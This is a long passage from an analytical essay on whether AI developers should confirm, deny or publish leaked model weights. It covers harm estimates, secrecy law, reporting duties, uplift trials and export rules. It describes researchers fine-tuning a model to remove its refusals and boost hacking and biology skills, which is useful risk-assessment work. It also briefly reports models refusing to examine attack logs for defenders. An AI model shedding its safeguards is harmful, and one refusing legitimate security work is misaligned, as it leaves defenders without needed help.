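In the invented example of 1,000 potential misusers, the leak alone gives 600 of them a working copy. Suppose that news of a confirmation reaches another 200 people who would misuse the model, and 60% of them get it to work. Those 120 additional misusers each have an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of causing serious harm, which adds 0.006 expected harms a year. An official release in the same example adds 0.0125, so the attention from a confirmation could alone add about half as much expected harm as a release.

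Confirmation draws less new attention to a leak that is already well known. The technology press covered the LLaMA leak within days, so a confirmation from Meta would have reached few people who hadn't already heard of it. Numbat had only 68 likes, so confirming that leak could have drawn much more new attention. The wording also matters, because a statement that describes the model's hacking ability would attract more people who want to misuse it than one that only says the files are genuine.

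Trying to suppress the files can have the same result. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. A copyright notice for a little-known upload could give this impression, and it could also come close to confirming that the files are genuine, as Meta's notices did. The notice may be worth the attention it draws if it removes the only copy in time, but if ten other sites already have the files, it may just help people choose what to download.

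### What silence reveals

A developer can't avoid all this by denying only the fakes and saying nothing about genuine leaks, because people will notice the pattern. Suppose 1,000 uploads appear under the developer's name, of which 50 are genuine. The developer denies nine-tenths of the 950 fakes and never comments on a genuine leak. That leaves 145 uploads without a comment, 50 of them genuine. Someone who initially gave a particular upload a 5% chance of being genuine should raise that to 34% when no denial comes. In the example with the $50,000 test, this is twice the threshold, so silence is enough to make the criminal go ahead.

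A developer's silence reveals nothing only if it responds to real and fake leaks in the same way. The CIA gave a famous noncommittal reply in the 1970s, when a journalist requested records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records. To follow the same policy, a developer must decline to comment even when it could easily and truthfully deny a leak and doing so would help its share price. If it makes even one exception, people may take its later silence as a sign that a leak is real.

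Anthropic has no such policy. In March 2026, after its draft announcement of Mythos became public, it acknowledged that it was testing the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Later that month, it told reporters that some of Claude Code's source code had leaked (Fortune, 2026). In April, it said it was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos (The Decoder, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*).

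Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of whether the Numbat leak is real. It could point to a fake, since a company this willing to admit leaks might have admitted a real one, or to a leak, since a hoax is easy to deny. However, it is unclear whether reporters asked Anthropic about the upload, and admitting to the loss of some documents has much less serious consequences than authenticating a dangerous model. The company may also have decided that an obscure hoax did not deserve publicity.

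How much a developer should worry about this depends on how much it costs to test the files. If anyone can test them for $50, little harm comes from letting people infer that a leak is real when the developer doesn't deny it, so the developer may as well deny fakes and protect people from malware. A developer whose models cost $50,000 to test has a better reason to stay silent about every alleged leak, real or fake. It can still warn people, before any leak, not to run code from unofficial copies of its models. That advice applies to real and fake copies alike, so repeating it after an alleged leak doesn't reveal whether the files are real.

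### Official acknowledgement in US secrecy law

American courts have long distinguished official statements from widespread belief. *Knopf v. Colby* (1975) concerned a book about the CIA by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA official, and John Marks, a former State Department official. The appeals court held that earlier reports and rumours did not free them to publish classified information. The court reasoned that a journalist's guess that something is true is quite different from a statement by someone in an official position to know.

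*Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990) set out when a government agency has acknowledged a secret and can no longer withhold it from someone who requests the records. The information requested must be as specific as the information already public and must match that information, and the earlier disclosure must have been official and documented.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there, but the US government refused to confirm or deny it. The Supreme Court let the government block the testimony. The majority reasoned that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could damage the trust of foreign intelligence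 services. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the location was no longer a secret and that the government was mainly trying to avoid embarrassment.

These cases support one objection to the fourth premise: people can reasonably learn something from an official statement even after hearing the same thing elsewhere. The test in *Fitzgibbon* also helps to judge how much a developer has revealed. "We have had a security incident" is official but not specific. Amodei's remark was also official, but it did not name Numbat or any other upload. Mensch's statement about Miqu was official and documented, and it referred to a particular set of files.

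But the analogy fails in an important respect, because the harm feared in *Zubaydah* came from the acknowledgement itself. A foreign government may tolerate a rumour about its cooperation with the CIA but have to respond to an admission, even if everyone already believed the rumour. Leaked weights do harm when people use them, and an official statement about where the weights came from is very little help to a criminal who already has a working copy.

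Outsiders can also test leaked weights by running them on a rented computer, but they have no such test for a claim about a secret prison. The comparison with secrecy law is therefore weak for models like Miqu that outsiders can easily test. It is closest for models that are very expensive to test, and for training logs and other documents that nobody outside the company can check.

The courts in these cases were deciding what the government could keep secret. They did not measure how much harm confirmation would cause, and judges usually defer to the government's predictions about national security. A company can't claim the state-secrets privilege for itself, and it may stay silent to protect its reputation as well as the public.

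### Warning defenders

The strongest reason to confirm a leak is that defenders also have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose emergency repairs would cost a hospital $50,000 and prevent $300,000 in damage if a powerful hacking model had leaked. The repairs are worth making only if the hospital thinks the chance of a real leak is above about 17%, the same threshold the criminal faces. If both put the chance at 5%, neither acts, and a public confirmation would push both past the threshold at the same time. Whether that reduces harm depends on who can act faster. A bank with a large security team might finish its repairs before anyone has the model running, but a small hospital might not.

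A developer can give defenders a head start by privately telling software makers, hospitals and power grid operators what has leaked and what it can do. This works best when a few organisations can fix the most serious weaknesses. The warning becomes harder to keep secret as more organisations receive it, and small organisations are likely to hear last.

Official confirmation can come late, as it did in a July 2026 incident in which no weights leaked. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind a break-in on the weekend of 11 July (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with GLM-5.2 because Anthropic's models refused to examine the logs. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face sooner, investigators there would at least have known where the attack came from.

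Confirmation can also help people recognise fakes. If a developer names the leaked model and describes what was taken, criminals will find it harder to pass off an unrelated file as the same leak. The developer could also publish checksums of the genuine files, but that would help misusers find a good copy too. For most purposes, a warning about the fakes is enough.

### Duties to report

The law may require a developer to report a leak to the authorities even if it doesn't want to tell the public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury,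 so a developer might not have to report a leak until someone has been hurt. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make it illegal for a developer to deny a dangerous leak that it knows is real.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers stolen weights more directly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that one of their most advanced models was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the theft of weights. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

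Under both sets of rules, a developer can tell the government that leaked files are genuine without confirming it publicly. Regulators can then warn likely victims, and criminals learn nothing from the report unless it leaks.

Disclosure rules for listed companies are different because their purpose is to inform investors. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Anthropic would find it hard to call the theft of its next leading model immaterial, so it would have difficulty keeping a policy of never commenting on leaks. But it would not have to state in the filing which upload contained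 the stolen weights, or whether any did.

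## Measuring the uplift from a release

The harm figures for the 1,000 would-be misusers are invented. To replace them with real ones, a developer would have to estimate how many people want to misuse the model, how many more of them would get a working copy from an official release, and how much a working copy raises each person's chance of causing harm. The best-known studies address only the increase in each person's chance of causing harm, although an official release mainly affects how many people get a working copy.

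### Benchmark comparisons

The cheapest method is to give the same test questions to a model and its competitors. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models. One test has 200 questions about routine laboratory work in molecular biology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. Beam came eighth out of 13 with 48.5%, and Kimi K3 came first with 59.3%. A score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert biologist.

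Beam therefore outperforms most experts by this measure, but anyone who wanted such a model could already download seven better ones. Reflection AI rated the biological risk from Beam as "Limited", partly because it saw no sign that Beam materially expanded threats compared with similar open models. It also warned that the test can't show whether a model would help someone finish an experiment. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often may look less capable than it would be once someone had removed its refusals.

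After a leak, a benchmark can help determine whether misusers already have an equally good model. It can't measure how many people an official release would reach, because scores don't depend on how easy the weights are to find. But it can measure how much current users of the leaked copy would gain from a better version. The developer can test this privately before making any decision, by downloading the leaked weights and running them and the originals on the same questions. If the leaked copy is quantised and scores five points lower, an official release at full precision would give people using that copy a model that scores five points higher.

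### Adapting a model for misuse

Attackers can retrain a model whose weights they have, so its score on the day of release may understate what they could do with it. OpenAI tried to measure the difference before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build such a model from scratch. The researchers retrained a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might.

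The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with almost every harmful request, and its general abilities hardly suffered. They trained further versions to do better at hacking puzzles and at biology with the help of a web browser. They compared these models with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards.

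The adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, which covers practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks, and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

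OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level its safety policy treats as highly dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues adapted only their own model, gpt-oss, so an attacker might have got better results from the other three models than the comparison showed. The added risk from gpt-oss would then be smaller than it looked. But the researchers' training data was limited and their tools were basic, so an attacker might also have got better results from gpt-oss.

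The numbers are out of date because much newer open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, are available. A developer deciding whether to publish a leaked model would have to repeat the experiment against current open models rather than rely on the finding that gpt-oss was less capable than o3.

The method suits leaked weights well. The developer could adapt the leaked copy and the official files with the same budget and compare the results. If the two sets of weights are identical, an attacker can do the same things with either. If the leaked copy is quantised or comes from an unfinished checkpoint, the official files may be a better starting point, and the experiment would measure how much better.

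Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of simulated attack before any open-weight release, covering many ways of modifying a model, including quantising it and merging it with others. They also recommend testing again after any material change in a model's training, abilities or method of release. Publishing the weights of a model previously offered only through a website would be such a change, so the safety tests for the website would not be enough.

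### Trials with people

A model can do well on tests without being much help to the person using it. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

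The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with is harmless. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

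Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. AI users also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

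Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. Their errors about both the baseline and the effect are a reason for caution when using expert predictions to fill gaps in a risk estimate.

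The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five of those with access to AI never uploaded a photo, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Homeland Security News Wire reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If newer models make fewer mistakes, a trial in 2026 might find a larger effect.

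AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. However, this trial measured correct answers and the laboratory trial measured completed experiments, so 4.16 and 1.4 do not estimate the same effect.

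In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This is another reason to compare a leaked model with closed models as well as with web search.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial, which tested an Amazon model before its release by asking non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. An earlier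 RAND trial, with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, had found no significant effect on plans for biological attacks.

The third group's design could be useful for studying leaks, because people who already have a leaked copy may later switch to official files. But Gupta and colleagues had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the second-day improvement could have come from the extra time to think. A similar trial of leaked weights would need some participants to keep using the leaked copy while others switched.

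None of the three recent trials included a group with a leaked copy. To measure how much a model helps people who have it, the researchers had to give participants working models, so nobody had to find a live torrent link or work out which tokenizer to use. The trials therefore don't measure how many people would fail to get a leaked model running but succeed with an official one.

These trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last laboratory session. One of the people who helped run the trial argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that rigorous long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules, and that researchers should ideally run new ones every six months. A developer whose weights have just leaked has even less time, so most of its evidence about uplift will have to come from studies done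 before the leak.

### Choosing whom to test

In his taxonomy of threat actors, James Zhang argues that nobody can interpret an evaluation properly without knowing what kind of attacker it is meant to represent. He describes attackers by their technical skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, existing equipment, money and time. He writes that if two laboratories assume different attackers, they are measuring uplift from different baselines.

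Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found little consistency in how they describe attackers. Magic, an AI coding company, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million for computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe their attackers at all. Zhang wants developers to publish a full profile of the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

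One of his examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and can spend less than $1,000. Another is a gang of five criminals with more money and more skill with AI, but only a few days and little knowledge of their target. The researcher mostly needs help with planning, while the gang needs facts. A trial that used undergraduates to answer biology questions would be a poor measure of how much a model would help either.

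For a leaked model, the most important boundary is between Zhang's two lowest levels of technical skill. People at the lowest level only use models through existing websites and apps. Those at the next level can run a model themselves, so many of them can already use the leaked copy. If researchers recruited only computer science students, they might wrongly conclude that an official release adds almost nothing. If they recruited only people who had never installed a model, nearly everyone might fail with both copies, and the researchers would miss the effect on people with slightly more skill. They should recruit from both levels and report each level's results separately.

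Tse and colleagues emphasize the model more than the attacker. They want developers to measure what a well-resourced group could do with the weights, then compare that with what existing tools and closed models allow. They complain that most evaluations lack a systematic comparison of this kind. That criticism applies even more strongly to leaks, because the comparison must also include the leaked copy.

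### A trial for leaked weights

A trial to measure the effect of an official release would need three groups. The first would have the next best tools, such as web search and the best open models its members could run. The second would have the same tools and also learn about the leak from a news report or a forum post. The third would have the same tools and the developer's official package, with its licence, instructions and supporting files. The researchers would give each group the same amount of time and money and count everyone in the results, including people who never got the model to work.

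Suppose that, as in the invented example, 60% of the second group and 85% of the third get a working copy. Suppose also that a person has a 20% chance of completing a test task with the model and a 10% chance without it.

| Group | Get a working copy | Complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Next best tools | None | 10% |
| Leaked copy as found | 60% | 16% |
| Official package | 85% | 18.5% |

The leak raises the success rate by 6 percentage points, and the official release adds another 2.5. A standard uplift study, which gives a working model to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, would find a difference of 10 points. That difference correctly measures the value of having the model, but it is four times the effect of the official release.

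Researchers would need about 3,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The difference in how many people get a working copy is much larger, so about 50 per group would be enough to detect it. It would therefore make sense to measure that difference in a small trial and multiply it by the benefit of a working model, taken from a standard uplift study. The result would probably overestimate the effect of a release, because people who get a working copy only because of the release are likely to be less skilled.

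Researchers could run a trial with a harmless open model made to look like a leak, since they could hardly ask volunteers to download stolen files that might contain malware. They might quantise the model, leave out the tokenizer and the instructions, and put the link among several dead ones. The test task could also be harmless, such as getting the model to summarise a long document on a rented computer. Because the trial would not depend on any particular stolen model, researchers could run it before the next leak.

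A study would need to handle online help carefully, because other users' instructions are a large part of what makes leaked files usable. Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them, so that nobody could get outside help. Researchers could give one group forum posts typical of the first few days after a leak, and another group posts typical of a month later. If the second group did almost as well as people with the official package, a developer would know that the effect of a release shrinks within weeks.

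Volunteers in a simulated leak may not behave like people who find a real one. Paid volunteers are probably less persistent than criminals who expect to make money, which would lead a study to overstate how much a release matters to criminals. Volunteers also know that a university won't infect their computers or sue them, so they may be bolder than curious novices would be with real stolen files, and the study would then understate how much a release matters to novices.

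Researchers could measure the effect of confirmation by adding a fourth group. Its members would get the same leaked copy as the second group, plus a statement from the supposed developer that the files were genuine. For this to be realistic, participants would need a reason to doubt the files and something to lose by trying them. The researchers could mix genuine files with fakes and make participants pay for each test out of their fee. They could vary the price to check whether confirmation matters more when testing is expensive, as the calculation about the criminal with $50,000 to risk suggests.

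### Tracking use after a release

A developer can't see most of what people do with published weights, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as monitoring modified versions on public hosting sites, sharing incident reports, and looking at how people abuse similar closed models. They also describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it to customers through an API, and published the weights only after further safety evaluations.

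A developer with a leaked model could copy part of this approach by first offering the model through its own website and studying the requests. This would give some idea of what people who can't run the leaked copy want to do with it. People who mean harm might stay away from a site that records their requests, so the developer would probably underestimate misuse. But it could still close the site if the results were alarming, whereas it could not recall published weights.

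The number of modified models is easier to observe. Counts of repackaged uncensored models and of image models that depict real people show that people modify open models on a large scale, and that attackers often won't have to do it themselves. They don't show how many people use these models to cause harm. They can also overstate the danger, because one modified model may appear in ten file formats.

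A version's purpose matters too. Someone who trains an image model to depict a particular celebrity undressed has already completed most of the steps needed to abuse that person. The purpose of a general language model without refusals is less clear, since a novelist may want one to write violent scenes and a security team may want one to test its own systems.

Download counts also don't show how many users want to cause harm, and automated downloads and private copies distort them. Suppose a modified model has 100,000 downloads, half of them by bots, and each real user downloads it three times. That leaves about 16,700 people. If one in 1,000 of them wants to cause serious harm, and the model adds 1 in 20,000 to each one's yearly chance of doing so, the expected increase is about 0.0008 serious harms a year. If one in ten wants to cause serious harm, the expected increase is about 0.08 a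 year, 100 times as high for the same download count.

Counting the harm directly would be better. For common abuses such as sexual deepfakes, researchers could compare the number of cases involving the leaked model before and after its official release. The number might have risen anyway as the leak spread, so they would also need to count cases involving a similar leaked model whose developer had not released it. Investigators would have to identify the model behind each image, which is difficult if users have merged it with others.

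Counting incidents after a release can't test an estimate of rare disasters. In the invented example, the release causes one additional serious harm every 80 years on average, so ten years without one would be the most likely outcome even if the estimate were exactly right. For such harms, a developer has to rely on benchmarks, simulated attacks, trials with people, and guesses about how many people would try to cause them.

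## Effects on later leaks, laws and safety thresholds

Benchmarks and trials measure what one model can do for the people who have it. The argument that a release changes nothing also depends on its fifth premise, that publishing a leaked model has no effects beyond that model. But potential leakers may expect the same treatment next time, the files acquire a new legal status, and other developers may start comparing their own models with the published one.

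### Rewarding leakers

If a developer announces that it will publish any of its models that leak, an employee who believes that everyone should have the weights has a stronger reason to copy them. The employee only has to get the files out once, because the developer will then add a licence, instructions and a permanent download page.

Some leakers may think this way. Someone asked Meta to add the LLaMA torrent to its official instructions, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the Miqu leak on a customer's over-enthusiastic employee. But neither the LLaMA leaker nor the Miqu leaker seems to have explained their reasons in public.

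Competitors could also profit from leaks. A start-up that couldn't build a business on stolen weights would gain from a leak it had no part in, and a less scrupulous company might pay someone to leak them.

In the invented example, a developer has a 10% yearly chance of a leak and would respond to one by publishing the weights. This adds 0.00425 expected harms for each year a copy circulates. If the policy of publishing emboldens leakers and raises the chance to 12%, the figure rises to 0.0051. The increase of 0.00085 is small compared with the 0.0125 that the first release adds directly. But if the policy became normal across the industry and had the same effect on 15 developers, the extra leaks would add about 0.0128, slightly more than the first release.

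A developer can reduce the reward for leaking by waiting before it publishes the leaked weights. NovelAI published its leaked image model 22 months after the leak, when it had already replaced the model, so its example gives future leakers little incentive. Deciding case by case also rewards leakers less than a standing promise to publish, although leakers will come to expect publication if the developer always chooses it.

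### The market for stolen copies

A policy of publishing stolen weights could discourage thieves who want money. A criminal who buys stolen weights is largely paying for something that others don't have, and will offer less if the developer might soon give the model away. Extortion also becomes harder, because a thief who threatens to post the files has less power over a company willing to post them itself.

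However, weights that anyone can download from a torrent already have almost no resale value. A thief who sells to a single gang or intelligence agency has a strong reason to keep the files off the internet. To destroy the value of that copy, the developer would have to publish a model that hardly anyone has. In the invented example, if only 10 of the 1,000 would-be misusers had bought a copy, publishing would raise the number with access to 850 and add 0.042 harms a year. That is more than three times the harm added by publishing a model that 600 of them can already use. The policy would therefore reduce the black-market value of stolen weights most in the cases where publishing is most dangerous.

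### Spending on security

A developer's spending on security depends partly on what it expects to lose in a leak. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $1 billion, and a security measure would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 5%. The measure would be worth up to $50 million a year to the developer. If publishing the leaked model would recover $400 million of that loss, the measure would be worth only up to $30 million a year.

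Publishing model weights can benefit a company commercially. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the frameworks of companies that release open-weight models often become industry standards, and it cites the widespread use of Llama.

A binding promise to publish whatever leaked could have the reverse effect on a company that sells access to its models. Publishing would let every hosting company compete with it, so it would have more reason to prevent leaks. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in June 2026 after a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Keeping the promise would also be expensive for such a company, so potential leakers might not believe it.

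Leading developers already make some sacrifices for security. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend its postponement of pretraining in January. Critics suspect that Anthropic's safeguards also protect its competitive interests. If so, the company has a commercial motive for guarding its weights, which would weaken if it could publish them profitably after a leak.

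There is very little evidence on any of these incentives. Nobody seems to have compared the number of leaks before and after a developer published a leaked model, and there are too few cases to learn much from. Publishing a leaked model probably encourages leakers who want open weights, but the size of this effect is unknown. It could either raise or lower security spending.

### Trade secrets and licences

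Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because other people don't generally know it. An official release ends this protection, and a leak may also end it.

In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reasoned that a trade secret posted on the internet can remain a secret if the posting is obscure or brief enough that the relevant people don't learn of it. But the program in that case, which unlocked copy-protected DVDs, had spread so widely that the association had probably lost its secret, and the court lifted an order against publishing the program. A developer that gets leaked weights removed within hours therefore has a better claim than one whose model has been on a popular torrent for a month. Either developer could still sue the person who took the files.

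Trade-secret law may matter more for weights than for most software. American copyright requires human authorship, and it is unsettled whether numbers a computer adjusted during training qualify. If they don't, a developer that publishes its weights gives up its strongest legal claim against companies that use them. Publishing them may also reveal methods the developer still uses in newer models.

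A licence can preserve some control over what companies do with published weights. A developer can also license the leaked copies without uploading anything, which allows companies that avoid unlicensed weights to use them.

### "Published" in US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict what people may send abroad, including software and technical information, but they do not cover anything that counts as "published". The current definition, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, includes unclassified software and technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through posting on a public website. It has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but none for AI models.

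A developer that posts its weights on a public page therefore usually takes them outside the export regulations. A licence that forbids sharing the files might prevent this, but an ordinary copyright claim would not. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that it does not count copyright as a restriction on sharing.

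The definition does not require the owner to do the posting. When the bureau consulted the public, one person pointed out that the definition did not appear to address information posted by someone other than the owner. The bureau agreed and replied that other laws dealt with such cases. Others warned that people could abuse the definition by posting something briefly on an obscure site. The bureau still kept it and confirmed that published material is not subject to the regulations. At the same time, the State Department was proposing a stricter rule for military data, under which an unauthorised disclosure would not put the data in the public domain.

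On a literal reading, weights are "published" once anyone can download them from a torrent, whoever started it. A stricter reading is that a thief cannot free a company's technology from export controls by violating those controls. The rule General Prohibition 10 gives this second reading some support. It forbids people to use, store, sell or pass on an item they know was exported illegally, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* explains. A company that knowingly downloaded illegally exported weights could therefore break the law itself. But the prohibition covers only items subject to the export regulations, so it would not apply if the leak took the weights outside them.

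An official release would remove most of this uncertainty. That would make little difference to criminals, but it could matter a great deal to a foreign company that is cautious about legal risk.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US government issued export controls that a leaked model could have loosened for other developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies from trusted countries. The bureau argued that even one diversion could be disastrous, because a terrorist group might gain permanent use of a model and further copying would be hard to stop.

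Published weights were exempt, as were modified versions whose extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 calculations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher.

The bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. It reasoned that someone who wanted to threaten US security would have no incentive to steal a model when they could download a better one. Officials would work out from widely used benchmarks how much training it took to match the best open model. Closed models trained with less than that needed no licence.

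For example, suppose that matching the best open model takes 2 × 10^26 calculations. A company with a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 needs a licence to export it. Then another company's model, trained with 5 × 10^26, leaks, and its developer officially publishes it. The threshold rises to about 5 × 10^26, which removes the licence requirement for the first company's model and possibly many others, although those models are as dangerous as before.

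The rule used the general definition of "published", which does not settle whether a leak counts as publication. If it does, the leak would already have raised the threshold, and the official release would not raise it again. The bureau listed "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among the people able to use a closed model, so theft alone evidently did not make a model open. But the bureau did not discuss cases where a thief then posts the weights publicly.

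The rule's security guidelines for foreign data centres were more specific, exempting "intentional publication" of weights, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A data centre that lost a model to hackers could hardly have relied on that exemption. The clause on weaker closed models did not use the word "intentional".

The government abandoned the controls on weights before anyone had to comply with them. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The Bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule about foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule was due to take effect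 on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The government can still try to control a particular model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export law novel. A customer with employees in Canada challenged it in court. One of the two powers the government cited covers only items subject to the export regulations, so Anthropic might have put the weights beyond that power by publishing them.

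Publishing a leaked successor would also have been awkward for Anthropic because the company would probably have had to consult the government first. In return for the end of the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, according to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

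China's draft controls of October 2026 treat public technology in a similar way, but their wording is less likely to exempt leaked models. The controls would cover 23 AI technologies and exempt any that are already public through open-source releases or papers, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A leak is neither, so a leaked Chinese model would probably remain controlled until its developer released it. The government could change the wording in the final list.

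### Small additions and a large total

The *International AI Safety Report* warns that judging each release by its marginal risk can lead to a "boiling frog" scenario. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than those already available, but regulators who accept every small increase can end up with a technology they would have rejected if it had arrived all at once.

Suppose expected serious harm starts at 0.05 a year, a regulator allows any release that raises the current total by no more than 5%, and developers publish one such model every month.

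| Releases | Expected serious harms a year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.0025 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.0043 |
| 24 | 0.161 | 0.0077 |
| 36 | 0.290 | 0.0138 |

After three years the total is almost six times as high, even though each increase the regulator approved was at most 5% and every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

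A leak can speed this up. In the invented example, a leak raises total expected harm from 0.05 to 0.08 without anyone's approval. If the regulator measures the next model against the new total, it will accept one that raises expected harm to 0.084. Before the leak, it would have refused to let a model raise the total to 0.084, because that would have been a 68% increase. An official release raises the total to 0.0925, so the next developer could raise it to about 0.097. The original developer's decision therefore affects what its competitors may do, which contradicts the fifth premise.

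Tse and colleagues point out a related weakness in comparisons made on the day of release, using the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 as their example. They argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get round a model's safeguards, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. But they also suggest basing the strictness of checks on how a model compares with the best closed models. Under that rule, a developer could publish increasingly dangerous weights as closed models improve without facing stricter checks, unless fixed limits also apply.

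### Safety policies that refer to other models

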